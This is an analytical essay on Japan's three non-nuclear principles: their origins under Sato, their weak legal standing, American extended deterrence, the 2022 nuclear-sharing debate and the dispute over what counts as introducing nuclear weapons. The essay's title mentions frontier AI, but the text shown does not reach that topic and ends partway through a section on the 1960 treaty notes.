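# Challenges to Japan's non-nuclear principles since 2022, and what they suggest about a pledge to forgo frontier AI

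## Japan's three non-nuclear principles and the American nuclear umbrella

The three non-nuclear principles are Japan's policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, not producing them and not permitting their introduction into Japanese territory. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced them in 1967, the Diet (Japan's parliament) endorsed them by resolution in 1971, and every prime minister since has publicly reaffirmed them. They are not a law. Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, including on the thousands of nuclear weapons in the American arsenal.

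Politicians have questioned this policy more openly since 27 February 2022, when former prime minister Shinzo Abe called for a debate about hosting American nuclear weapons, as some NATO countries do. Most of the argument is about the non-introduction principle, which bars anyone from bringing nuclear weapons into Japanese territory. According to the Jiji Press report *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), the government of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi is considering writing an exception to that principle into the security documents it plans to revise at the end of 2026. The choice of that principle and that kind of document stems from how Japan built the policy and how little of it is law.

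### From Sato's answer to a Diet resolution

Sato stated the principles on 11 December 1967, while answering questions in the Budget Committee of the House of Representatives, the Diet's lower house. According to the English text in *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he described his responsibility as keeping Japan safe while "not possessing, not producing and not permitting the introduction of nuclear weapons", in line with the country's Peace Constitution.

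Umebayashi (2004), in *Global Nuclear Disarmament and Northeast Asia Security*, found in the Diet minutes that each of these elements was in place about a decade earlier. In 1954 the deputy prime minister, Taketora Ogata, told a committee that Japan's own forces would not have atomic weapons, but that Japan should not interfere with what American forces in the country possessed. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi reversed the position on American forces. He told the Diet that Japan would never allow the United States to bring nuclear weapons in, because the country might otherwise become a missile base and get caught up in American nuclear strategy.

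Sato had both diplomatic and domestic reasons to turn these positions into a formula. The United States had controlled Okinawa since 1945 and had kept nuclear weapons there since 1954, and Sato wanted the islands back. Kuramitsu (2026), in *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*, places the announcement in the middle of negotiations over their return, in which American officials regarded the weapons as the hardest issue because Japanese opposition to them was so strong. Okinawa returned to Japan in 1972 without the weapons. Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, gives much of the credit for Sato's formula to an anti-nuclear movement that had grown out of the mass petition of 1954–55 and that by the 1960s was picketing visits by American warships.

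On 24 November 1971 the House of Representatives adopted the principles in a resolution. Until then they had been government policy, which the government could presumably drop. *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'*, from Japan Press, a news service close to the Japanese Communist Party, quotes Sato's government as explaining at the time that the Diet was now declaring the principles "as a national will". This status is called *kokuze*, usually translated as national policy. It means a guideline for government that the Diet has affirmed and that carries great political weight but no legal force.

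The Diet reaffirmed the principles several times. *非核三原則について* ("On the three non-nuclear principles", 2022), a briefing paper from the office of former foreign minister Katsuya Okada, lists resolutions by the foreign affairs committees of both houses in 1976, by the full lower house in 1978 and by both full houses in 1982. The lower-house committee's resolution of 27 April 1976 has the strictest wording. Kuramitsu quotes the committee as telling the government to implement the principles faithfully "as established national policy, under all circumstances". The phrase "under all circumstances" is hard to reconcile with an exception for emergencies.

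Prime ministers of the 1970s described the resolutions as strongly binding on later cabinets. Takeo Miki said in 1975 that no future cabinet could alter the principles, and Takeo Fukuda compared them to the Constitution in February 1978. A few weeks later Fukuda said more precisely that any government had to defend them "as long as the resolution is in place". Under that condition, the Diet could release later governments from the principles by passing another resolution.

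In 2002 Fukuda's son Yasuo, then chief cabinet secretary, used the comparison with the Constitution to opposite effect. He said that since people were now calling for changes to the Constitution, the principles might change too. After an uproar, he went back to the Diet and reaffirmed that the principles were unchangeable, though Umebayashi complains that he didn't explain why. Public anger held the government to the principles, which no court would have done.

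Governments of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has led Japan for most of the time since 1955, have consistently refused to write the principles into law. Albessard attributes this to a wish to keep the rejection of nuclear weapons from overshadowing Japan's reliance on American ones. Because the principles rest on a Diet resolution rather than a statute, a cabinet that departed from them in a crisis would have to face the voters but would not have broken the law.

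### Extended deterrence and the four pillars

A country deters an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more from the response than it could gain from the attack. Extended deterrence applies that threat to attacks on an ally. In Japan's case, it is the American commitment to defend the country with all available forces, including nuclear ones, often called the nuclear umbrella. The 1960 security treaty between the two countries does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. The protection depends on leaders in Beijing, Pyongyang and Moscow believing that an American president might risk nuclear war for Japan's sake. Japanese leaders have to believe it too, or they will start looking for more reliable protection.

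China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, weeks before Sato took office. In January 1965, according to declassified Japanese documents cited in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *The U.S. nuclear umbrella, past and future* (2008), Sato told the American government that Japan expected immediate nuclear retaliation if war broke out with China. President Lyndon Johnson reaffirmed the American guarantee that month. Albessard recounts that Sato replied that he could not possibly report this in public, given how the Japanese felt about nuclear weapons.

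When Sato first stated the three non-nuclear principles in the Diet on 11 December 1967, he also explained that, under those principles and the Constitution, he would rely on the United States to keep Japan safe. China had carried out six nuclear tests by then. Sato had twice asked President Johnson whether the security treaty covered a nuclear attack on Japan, and Johnson had promised to protect Japan against any kind of attack. The Foreign Ministry's one-sentence extract omits this explanation, but Umebayashi translates a longer passage that includes it.

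Sato set out the combination formally on 30 January 1968, in what became known as the four pillars of Japan's nuclear policy:

- the three non-nuclear principles;
- work towards nuclear disarmament, beginning with whatever steps are practicable;
- reliance on American nuclear deterrence against nuclear threats, with Japan's own forces to meet a conventional invasion;
- the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

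During the first item, members shouted that he was lying. Shinohara's (2019) study of how the Socialist opposition questioned ministers, *日本社会党による国会質問の一側面*, identifies this speech as the first in which a prime minister used the phrase "three non-nuclear principles" (*hikaku san-gensoku*).

Umebayashi and Albessard read the speech in much the same way, although their sympathies differ. Umebayashi, who wants a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Northeast Asia, argues that three of the pillars already existed and that Sato's innovation was the reliance on American deterrence. Umebayashi thinks this reliance has weakened the other commitments ever since. Albessard writes that Sato wanted to limit the scope of the principles so that they would not interfere with deterrence.

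People who now want to loosen the policy can use that history to argue that, because Japan gave up nuclear weapons as part of a package that included American protection, a principle that weakens the protection should give way. But in 1971 and 1976 the Diet adopted the principles without the rest of the package. The committee that wrote "under all circumstances" did so eight years after Sato's speech, when the American umbrella was already well known.

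Practice was looser than either text. A secret 1960 understanding between Kishi and President Dwight Eisenhower let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call at Japanese ports without consultation. A former top Foreign Ministry official admitted this in interviews described in The Japan Times' *Come clean on secret agreement* (2009). In 1969, Sato and President Richard Nixon reached another secret understanding, which according to Kuramitsu could have allowed the United States to bring nuclear weapons back in extreme circumstances.

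### Which parts are law

Four kinds of restraint apply to nuclear weapons in Japan, and they differ considerably in what they cover and who could remove them.

| Restraint | What it covers | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Diet resolutions, 1971 onwards | Possession, production and introduction | The Diet, by passing a new resolution |
| National Security Strategy, 2022 | A commitment to observe the three principles | The cabinet, without a vote in the Diet |
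| Atomic Energy Basic Act, 1955 | Any military use of atomic energy | The Diet, by amending the act |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ratified 1976 | Making, acquiring or receiving nuclear weapons | The Japanese government, by withdrawing on three months' notice |

The Atomic Energy Basic Act predates Sato's formula by twelve years. Its second article limits research, development and use of atomic energy to peaceful purposes. Umebayashi found no sign in the minutes that any Diet member argued for keeping a military option open. Members worried instead that the government might secretly divert material from the civilian programme.

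The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was harder for Japan to accept. It commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Japan signed on 3 February 1970 but took six more years to ratify. *我が国の取組み* ("Japan's efforts"), a handbook chapter from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, summarises the domestic objections: the treaty did not spell out the nuclear powers' duty to disarm, it did not guarantee the safety of other countries, it ran for a long time, and China and France had not joined. The government signed anyway, partly because nearly a hundred countries had already done so and refusing might have suggested that Japan wanted its own bomb.

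Albessard adds that Japan would join the NPT only if the treaty was compatible with extended deterrence. It was compatible because, although it forbids Japan to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, the United States and its allies read it as allowing American forces to keep their own nuclear weapons on an ally's territory under American control.

The non-introduction principle has no law behind it. *Defense of Japan 2012*, the Ministry of Defense's annual white paper, called all three principles "a fixed national policy" and cited the Basic Act and the NPT as legal bars to making or possessing nuclear weapons, but it cited no law against letting someone else bring them in.

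When Japan and the United States revised their security treaty in 1960, they exchanged notes requiring the United States to consult Japan before making major changes to the equipment of its forces there. The Foreign Ministry has long said that bringing in nuclear warheads would be such a change, although the two governments have disagreed about what counts as bringing them in. Through the non-introduction principle, Japan has in effect said in advance that it would refuse. A cabinet could still agree without changing any law. Okada acknowledged this in 2010, when as foreign minister he told the Diet that a government might have to allow a temporary port call in an emergency.

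Sato invoked the Constitution, but it does not clearly rule out nuclear weapons. Article 9 renounces war and bans "war potential", but the government reads it as allowing the minimum armed force that self-defence requires, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Constitution and the Basis of Defense Policy*. Kishi argued in 1957 that nuclear weapons did not necessarily exceed that limit, but that Japan should refuse them as a matter of policy.

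A Japanese government that wanted its own bomb would therefore have to persuade the Diet to amend the Basic Act and then openly leave the NPT, whereas admitting American weapons would require neither step. This is probably the main reason pressure since 2022 has focused on the non-introduction principle, while support for a Japanese bomb has remained a minority position.

### The sentence in the 2022 strategy

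The cabinet states its own commitment to the principles in the National Security Strategy, which ranks above the other two security documents, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. According to the Ministry of Defense's *Strategic Documents of National Security and Defense*, the National Security Council decided on all three and the cabinet approved them on 16 December 2022.

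The sentence now in dispute is the third of five "fundamental principles" near the start of the strategy. In the provisional English translation, the Cabinet Secretariat's *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022), Japan will adhere to the "basic policy" of keeping its forces for defence alone, not becoming a military power that endangers others, and "observing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles". The next principle makes the alliance with the United States, "including the provision of extended deterrence", the cornerstone of Japan's security policy, so the strategy still pairs the two commitments as Sato did.

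The Japanese original, in Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *国家安全保障戦略2022* (2022), is firmer than the English translation. It ends with *kongo mo kawaranai*, meaning that the basic policy of upholding the principles "will not change in future either". This adds a promise not to revise the policy to the translation's statement of what Japan will do. Yet the cabinet wrote the strategy to last about ten years and included a clause allowing revision if it expected important changes in the security environment. Four years later, the Takaichi government is revising the strategy.

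Kyodo News reported on 5 November that the leading option would keep the three principles as they are and add a position allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). The 2022 sentence might then remain unchanged, with a qualification near it. In July the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, had told reporters that the government "firmly adheres" to the principles "as its policy position" but declined to say whether it would review them, according to *Japan Says It Remains Committed to Nonnuclear Principles*. The cabinet can make the change on its own authority, and the reported plan does not include the vote needed to repeal the Diet's resolutions.

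## Nuclear sharing: Abe's 2022 proposal and whether it would protect Japan

In nuclear sharing, a country without nuclear weapons hosts American ones and helps plan and prepare for their use, as several NATO members do. For Japan this would be a much bigger step than the emergency exception the Takaichi government is considering, because American bombs would sit in Japanese depots in peacetime and Japanese pilots would train to drop them. Shinzo Abe called for a debate on the idea in February 2022. A panel of his party, the LDP, turned it down within three weeks, but it has come up twice more since then, and some of its supporters have misunderstood how it works.

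### How NATO's arrangement works

Junichi Fukuda (2024), in *Points to keep in mind when discussing "nuclear sharing and nuclear introduction"*, uses the scholar Yoko Iwama's definition of nuclear sharing, in which the United States stores nuclear bombs on an ally's territory in peacetime. The ally plans for their use and keeps aircraft that can carry them. If war breaks out and NATO decides to use the bombs, the United States hands them over and the ally loads them onto its own aircraft.

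The United States is believed to keep about 100 B61 nuclear bombs in Europe for this purpose. *LDP's Security Research Commission Must Not Betray the People* (Sakurai, 2022) lists the hosts as Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, although a Financial Times article quoted in the newsletter walberque gives the number as six. The aircraft are "dual-capable" fighters, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Junichi Fukuda expects the F-35A to replace all the older models.

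NATO's account of its nuclear policy describes American control and custody of the bombs as "absolute". A host can fly a nuclear mission only if NATO's Nuclear Planning Group approves it and the American president authorises it, according to the Stimson Center's *Japan's Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance*. People often call this a "dual key" system because the United States and the host must both agree. The host can refuse to let its aircraft deliver the bombs, but it can't use them on its own or stop the president from using other American weapons.

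NATO members discuss nuclear policy, plans, forces and exercises in the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO founded in 1966. Every member except France belongs to it, including those that host no bombs, so some writers distinguish "hardware" sharing, which involves bombs and aircraft, from "software" sharing, which is consultation. "Nuclear sharing" usually means the hardware kind.

Nuclear sharing grew out of European doubts about American protection that resemble Japan's today. The first American nuclear weapons for use in a European war arrived in 1954. From 1957 the United States gave its allies missiles, kits for converting fighter-bombers to carry atomic bombs, and training, according to the PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025). In the 1960s American strategy came to rely less on massive nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces, and the allies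 worried that the United States might no longer use nuclear weapons to defend them. Junichi Fukuda describes sharing as part of the reassurance they received in exchange for promising not to build their own. The Oxford Research Group reports that Greece took part from 1960 until 2001, when it retired its last nuclear-capable strike aircraft and did not replace them with others that could carry nuclear weapons.

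Politicians in Japan often run sharing together with other arrangements that would put American nuclear weapons at Japan's service.

| Arrangement | Are there weapons on the ally's territory? | Who would deliver them? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | No | American forces | Japan's talks with the United States since 2010 |
| Port call | Only during the visit | American forces | The submarine USS Kentucky at Busan, South Korea, in July 2023 |
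| American-only storage | Yes | American forces | American bombs at Lakenheath in England, until their removal between 2004 and 2008 |
| Nuclear sharing | Yes | The ally's forces, once the United States releases the weapons | Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey |
| National arsenal | Yes, and the country owns them | The country's own forces | France |

These options would face different obstacles in Japan. Consultation conflicts with none of the three non-nuclear principles. Port calls by nuclear-armed ships and American-only storage conflict with the non-introduction principle. Sharing does too, and it also raises questions under the Atomic Energy Basic Act and the Constitution because Japan's own forces would prepare to use the bombs.

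### The debate of February and March 2022

Abe, who still led the LDP's largest faction, made his remarks on a Fuji TV programme on Sunday 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. He said that Japan had its three principles but "should not treat as a taboo" a discussion of how the world is kept safe. The Japan Times reported that he also argued Russia might not have invaded Ukraine if Ukraine had kept some of the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. He did not propose that Japan adopt nuclear sharing, and according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Japan PM Abe Seeks Debate over Nuclear Weapons* (2022), he insisted in the same broadcast that Japan must keep the goal of eliminating nuclear arms. Some later papers, including Albessard's, date the remarks to March, but Jiji's story appeared that Sunday morning.

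Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who represents a Hiroshima district, rejected the idea the next day. He told the upper house's budget committee that sharing was "unacceptable" for a country that upheld the three principles (Nakagawa and Higuchi, 2022, *Prime Minister Kishida rejects nuclear-sharing option*). In a written interview with the Chugoku Shimbun, a Hiroshima newspaper, he added that the Atomic Energy Basic Act was an obstacle. The sharing he rejected was an arrangement in which the host country's own warplanes can carry American nuclear weapons, according to his definition in Higuchi (2022), *Prime Minister Kishida, in Chugoku Shimbun interview, stresses adherence*.

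Several politicians nevertheless wanted the debate that Abe had asked for. The Japan News' *Calls grow for Japan to seek nuclear sharing arrangement* (2022) quotes Tatsuo Fukuda, who chaired the LDP's General Council, saying that Japan should not avoid the discussion. His father, Yasuo, had caused the 2002 uproar over the same principles. Sanae Takaichi, then the LDP's policy chief, said the party should not shut down debate on "making an exception" to the non-introduction principle. Yuichiro Tamaki, who led the opposition Democratic Party for the People, also wanted a thorough discussion of the three principles.

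The Japan Innovation Party (Ishin), then a conservative opposition party, went furthest. Its leader, Ichiro Matsui, wanted to discuss leasing American nuclear submarines and dismissed the three principles as part of a "bygone era", according to FCCJ's *LDP hawks' push for 'discussion' on nuclear sharing rings media alarm bells* (2022). Ishin also called for the principles to be reassessed, but dropped that demand a day later after strong criticism. It still called for a debate on nuclear sharing in the proposal it submitted to the Foreign Ministry on 3 March. Japan Press Weekly's *Shii demands retraction of 'Ishin' party's proposal toward 'nuclear sharing' arrangement* (2022) reports that the Communist Party's leader demanded that Ishin withdraw this proposal too, because sharing could draw Japan into a nuclear war.

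Kishida had the support of Komeito, then the LDP's junior coalition partner. Defence Minister Nobuo Kishi, Abe's younger brother, also dismissed the idea of hosting American weapons. The Lowy Institute suspects that Kishi was following the prime minister's line and may have privately disagreed. On 10 March Kishida told the budget committee that his government would not debate sharing, though he accepted that parties and the public might. *In upper house budget committee, Prime Minister stresses adherence* (Yamamoto, 2022) records an opposition member urging him to rebuke his party's senior figures, which he did not do.

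The LDP settled its position on 16 March, when its Security Research Commission heard three experts behind closed doors. Hiroyuki Miyazawa, the commission's acting secretary-general, told reporters afterwards that no legislator present had spoken in favour of a review and that everyone understood that nuclear sharing was unsuitable for Japan. He saw no benefit in it, saying that using nuclear weapons would bring nuclear retaliation and that Japan would become a target as soon as the weapons arrived.

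Sakurai, a conservative commentator, gives the fullest account of that meeting. She is furious that all three experts opposed sharing and that the commission had invited nobody who favoured it, when polls showed that most people wanted a discussion. Her objection to the procedure is fair, since a panel of witnesses who all held the same view was unlikely to test it, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. The LDP's recommendations to the government the next month left out sharing.

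### What the case for sharing has to show

Abe asked for a debate and never set out a full argument. Put together from his remarks and those of later supporters, the case for sharing rests on four claims:

1. Russia attacked Ukraine because Ukraine had given up its nuclear weapons.
2. Hosting American nuclear weapons makes NATO allies safer, or at least gives them a say in how the United States uses them.
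3. Japan would get the same benefit.
4. The benefit would outweigh the dangers and costs.

### Ukraine's weapons

Ukraine inherited thousands of Soviet warheads in 1991 and gave them up over the following years in return for promises about its security. Many people besides Abe have concluded that this was a mistake. The Stimson Center notes that some American policymakers agree, and cites an interview in which Bill Clinton said his own part in the deal was to blame for Russia's invasion.

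But Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. Although the warheads were on its territory, Moscow held the codes needed to launch the long-range missiles. Stimson adds that Ukraine lacked the money and expertise to maintain the weapons. A defender of Abe's argument can reply that Ukrainian engineers might have found a way around the codes in time, and that Russia would have hesitated to invade a country that might have a usable bomb. That is possible, but Ukraine would have had to gain control of the weapons as a poor new state, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States, so nobody can say with much confidence that it would have had an arsenal in 2022.

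Even if Abe was right about Ukraine, his example supports a national arsenal rather than nuclear sharing. Ukraine would have owned its weapons, whereas under sharing Japan would not own any and could not fire them without American permission. Ukraine in 1991 resembled a NATO host in that another government controlled the weapons on its soil, though in Ukraine's case that government was a future enemy. Stimson also attributes to Abe the argument that Russia would not have invaded Ukraine if it had belonged to NATO. That is an argument for an alliance, which Japan has had with the United States since the 1950s.

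In *Should Japan have a nuclear-sharing agreement?* (2023), Koichi Hamada, an economist who advised Abe, argues that Russia's nuclear arsenal deterred the United States and NATO from defending Ukraine directly. China also has a nuclear arsenal, and might expect the same restraint if it attacked Taiwan or Japan. The comparison isn't exact, since the United States has a treaty obligation to defend Japan and had none to defend Ukraine. But it helps explain why Japanese leaders have become more nervous about extended deterrence. CSIS's *Exploring Tactical Nuclear Possibilities in Japan* names former LDP secretary-general Toshimitsu Motegi and Katsutoshi Kawano, a former head of the Self-Defense Forces' Joint Staff, among those who have publicly expressed doubts.

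### What a host country gets

Sharing would help with that worry only if it made an American president more likely to use nuclear weapons for Japan, or made Beijing think so. The main problem is that the president could still refuse, which is what people with this worry fear. Junichi Fukuda argues that sharing starts from confidence in American protection, so it can't make up for a lack of it.

Some prominent supporters seem to have missed this. Stimson quotes Takeo Akiba, later the head of Japan's National Security Secretariat, arguing that sharing would send Beijing and Pyongyang a message that any nuclear decision "lies with Japan, not the United States". It would send no such message, because the United States would keep the weapons locked up until war began and could then decide not to release them. Hamada compares a nuclear deterrent to a stick that a victim carries to prevent another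 beating, and says that under Abe's proposal Japan would merely borrow the stick.

The best reply is that sharing has always served more to reassure allies than to deter enemies. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the 1960s, said that it took only 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. On this view, a nervous ally needs something visible, even if it adds little military power. Otherwise the ally might eventually build its own bomb. Accepting American weapons despite fierce opposition at home might also show adversaries how committed a Japanese government was to the alliance. Junichi Fukuda thinks sharing should be judged mainly by such political effects and that its purely military value is marginal.

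NATO members get a say in nuclear planning through the Nuclear Planning Group, which they can join without hosting bombs. Finland and Sweden were about to join when *Nuclear weapons sharing 2023* (2023), a survey from the Federation of American Scientists, appeared. Host countries may have more influence in the group's discussions because they take more of the risk, although that is hard to demonstrate. Hosting also gives them the power to refuse a mission by their own aircraft. Japan already has a loosely similar arrangement, since the United States must consult it before launching air strikes or other direct combat operations from bases in Japan.

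So a Japanese government that wants more influence over American nuclear plans could ask to strengthen the talks it already has. Ishin moved partway toward this position. By the summer of 2022, according to Stimson, the party accepted that NATO-style sharing would add little to Japan's security, but argued that debating it would make the country think about how to take part in American nuclear planning.

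### Whether it would work in Asia

NATO designed its nuclear-sharing arrangement for a land war. During the Cold War, short-range aircraft from West Germany could have reached an advancing Soviet army, and the bombs are still suited to that purpose. A war over Japan or Taiwan would take place mostly at sea and in the air.

The F-35A is the natural candidate for a Japanese nuclear bomber, because Japan already flies it. Junichi Fukuda gives its combat radius as about 1,240 kilometres, enough to reach Shanghai from Okinawa and return, but not Beijing. The aircraft would have to fly from forward bases that China has long prepared to attack with missiles, and the tankers that could refuel them in the air are easy to detect. Albessard also points out that Japan lacks strategic depth, meaning enough territory to keep important forces far from the enemy. Japan is a narrow chain of islands close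 to China, so moving the bombs inland would not take them far.

The United States doesn't need to base nuclear weapons in Japan to protect it. It can keep nuclear-armed submarines at sea and fly nuclear-armed bombers over the ocean from Guam, Alaska or the American mainland.

A supporter could answer that Japan need not copy the European model. Junichi Fukuda takes this reply seriously and goes through the alternatives:

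- **Ballistic missile submarines.** The United States already has some that carry low-yield warheads, and they could visit Japanese ports. Visits would give away the position of vessels that depend on hiding, however, and China might mistake even a small missile of this type for the start of an all-out attack. Japan could not share in operating them.
- **Bombers with long-range cruise missiles.** An adversary can see them arrive, and a president can recall them before they fire. Their bases would still be exposed, and the Japanese government reads the Constitution as forbidding Japan to own long-range bombers.
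- **The SLCM-N.** This is a planned American nuclear-armed cruise missile launched from submarines, expected around 2034. Attack submarines are hard to find and destroy, and Fukuda doesn't rule out a Japanese submarine carrying the missile. Japan's submarines are not nuclear-powered, though, and would be less likely to survive.
- **Ground-launched missiles.** Mobile launchers would be hard to destroy and quick to fire. The United States has no plans for a nuclear version, and to fire quickly it would want to keep the warheads on the missiles at all times, which leaves little room for handing them to an ally in wartime.

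American forces could use any of these without Japanese help, but they would need Japan's permission to enter and, in some cases, a place to stay. The stronger military proposals therefore call for loosening the non-introduction principle and give little reason to adopt nuclear sharing as well.

Fukuda also doubts that the matter is urgent. He cites a Pentagon estimate that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, compared with about 1,770 strategic warheads that the United States had deployed in 2024. As the numbers draw closer, the United States might hesitate to intervene in a regional war for fear that it could turn nuclear. Since any new arrangement would take years to prepare, he thinks Japan should discuss the options now. This is a reasonable case for the debate Abe asked for, but a weaker one for the particular arrangement he mentioned.

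### Targets, treaties and other costs

Miyazawa's main objection was that Japan would become a target, but supporters can say that it already is one. North Korea claims to have a warhead small enough for short-range missiles, and Stimson notes that such weapons could hit the American bases at Iwakuni and Sasebo. China would have even more reason to strike bases in Japan during a war over Taiwan.

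Hosting the bombs would still make the danger worse. Japan would probably have only a few storage sites, and their locations would not stay secret for long. In a crisis, an attacker would want to destroy the bombs before aircraft could carry them away, and might use nuclear weapons to be sure. American and Japanese leaders would know this and feel pressure to use the bombs before losing them. Submarines at sea create much less of this pressure, which is another reason to doubt that bombs on Japanese airfields would make Japan safer.

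Analysts disagree about whether nuclear sharing with Japan would violate the NPT. Article I bars nuclear-armed members from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II bars the other members from receiving them. Stimson concludes that NATO-style sharing with Japan would "inevitably violate" these articles and might cause the treaty to collapse, but Junichi Fukuda writes that sharing is generally understood to be compatible with the treaty.

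Whether nuclear sharing complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is disputed because the arrangement would change in wartime. In peacetime the United States keeps custody of the bombs, which is easier to defend. In war it would hand them over to its allies, which looks very much like the transfer that Article I prohibits. The United States has argued since the 1960s that the treaty would no longer apply once a decision to go to war had been made. Critics have long objected that this would suspend the treaty just when nuclear weapons were about to be used.

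NATO's second defence is that its arrangements were in place before the negotiations and that the United States and the Soviet Union took them into account when they agreed the text. Japan could not claim this, because it joined the treaty without any such arrangement and would be asking other members to accept a new one. "Inevitably" may be too strong, given how long NATO's reading has survived, but Japan's position would be harder to defend than Germany's or Italy's.

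Nuclear sharing might also require the Diet to amend the Atomic Energy Basic Act. Towns near the depots would have to accept them, and Japan and the United States would have to agree on who paid. Fukuda also asks whether an aide would need to accompany the prime minister with a Japanese version of the American president's "nuclear football", the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

### The awkward example of Belarus

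On the day Abe appeared on television, Belarus held a referendum that removed from its constitution the commitment to stay free of nuclear weapons. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, said the next day that the change allowed Belarus to host nuclear weapons and "could lead to further instability". According to *Nuclear weapons sharing 2023*, Russia had said by November 2023 that it was transferring nuclear-capable delivery systems to Belarus and training Belarusian personnel to use them. Russia also claimed to have placed nuclear weapons there.

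On paper, Russia's stationing of nuclear weapons in Belarus looks a lot like NATO's nuclear sharing. Vladimir Putin made the comparison when he announced the plan, pointing out that the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its allies for decades. Russia can also use NATO's legal defence. Ivanova (2023), in a paper for the Belarusian think tank Minsk Dialogue, notes that American forces keep custody of NATO's bombs in peacetime, and Russia can say the same about its weapons in Belarus.

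Supporters of sharing therefore have to explain why hosting would steady East Asia when it unsettled Eastern Europe. Their best answer is that Russia moved its weapons into Belarus while it was invading Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory, whereas NATO's bombs had been in place for decades and belonged to a defensive alliance. On this view, the effect of hosting depends on whether the weapons protect a country from attack or give cover to an attacker.

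This is a real difference, but American bombs in Japan would also be a new deployment during a period of tension, and China would probably describe them much as Matsuno described the ones in Belarus. China has already objected to Abe's call for a discussion. Nobody has invaded Belarus since the weapons supposedly arrived, but there is no sign that anybody was planning to, so it isn't good evidence that hosting protects a country. A more certain effect of hosting is that Japan would find it much harder to criticise the next country that hosted Russian or Chinese bombs.

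### From Ishiba's "Asian NATO" to Takaichi's refusal

Shigeru Ishiba revived the idea in September 2024, shortly before he became prime minister. In an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, he warned that extended deterrence would stop working in Asia as North Korea and China built up their nuclear forces and Russia passed nuclear technology to North Korea. He proposed an "Asian version of NATO" and said it would have to consider American nuclear sharing and the introduction of nuclear weapons into the region.

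Earlier that month he had described sharing differently. In an online debate among candidates for the LDP leadership, he said that it meant "sharing the decision-making process" and so basically did not violate the three non-nuclear principles. That is true if sharing means only consultation, but not if it means hosting nuclear weapons, as some NATO countries do.

Junichi Fukuda's paper is largely a response to this confusion. Fukuda writes that if Ishiba meant consultation, he needed to say what was missing from the existing talks. Those talks began in 2010 and reached ministerial level in July 2024. If Ishiba meant bombs and aircraft, Japan would have to change the non-introduction principle. Fukuda also doubts that an Asian NATO would help much, since Japan, South Korea and Australia see the threat from China differently. Any arrangement to host weapons would probably be a bilateral deal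 with the United States.

The most detailed proposal is the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Toward Improving the Effectiveness of Extended Deterrence in the Japan-U.S. Alliance* (June 2025), which grew out of a workshop in Honolulu with three former senior American officials and officers. The Japanese participants, including Kawano, his successor Koji Yamazaki, two other retired commanders and Junichi Fukuda, wrote the recommendations.

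The group wanted to replace the non-introduction principle with "Do not let the opponent strike Japan by nuclear weapons". It argued that the existing rule would keep nuclear-armed American forces out of Japan during a war over Taiwan, when they might be needed most, and cited Okada's 2010 statement on emergency port calls as a precedent. The group also proposed sending Japanese officers to train with the American units that handle nuclear weapons, and having Japanese fighters escort American bombers.

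The paper was more tentative on sharing, suggesting that Japan consider preparing storage sites, training personnel and making its F-35As able to carry nuclear bombs. Eight months earlier, Fukuda had called this combination of aircraft and bomb unlikely to be the best one for the region because of its short range and vulnerable bases. The recommendation doesn't address either problem. The paper gave a clearer military reason for letting submarines armed with the SLCM-N visit Japanese ports.

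On 24 February 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi told the lower house that she would not accept a framework in which Japan jointly managed American nuclear weapons, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Reiterates Eagerness to Enact Budget in Time* (2026). Her coalition partner Ishin, which had promoted nuclear sharing more than any other party, still supported such a framework. A poll that month found growing interest among legislators in at least exploring the idea.

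Her refusal is consistent with what she said in March 2022, when she asked the LDP to keep open the possibility of an exception to the non-introduction principle, which bans bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. An exception would let American forces bring in their own nuclear weapons without Japan providing bombers or depots or sharing in the decision. Jiji Press' *Experts Cautious about Revising Japan's Nonnuclear Principles* reports that Yamazaki focused on the same principle when he addressed the government's expert panel in June 2026. He called for revising it, and one panel member thought this might be possible if the United States asked.

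## What counts as introducing a nuclear weapon into Japan

Japan and the United States have never agreed on what counts as bringing a nuclear weapon into Japan. Both accept that storing a nuclear bomb at an American base there would count. They disagree about whether it would count if a submarine docked at Yokosuka, the American naval base near Tokyo, with a nuclear missile on board and left with it three days later. Most of the current argument is about such visits.

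### The Japanese and American readings

The dispute goes back to the 1960 notes to the security treaty, which require consultation before major changes in American forces' equipment. The notes don't mention nuclear weapons, ships or ports. On 6 January 1960, Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama and the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, initialled an unpublished Record of Discussion. It defined such changes as "the introduction into Japan of nuclear weapons" and the construction of bases for them, but did not define "introduction". In 2010, the expert panel that Japan's Foreign Ministry had appointed to examine the secret agreements reported that the negotiators had reached no common understanding of the word.

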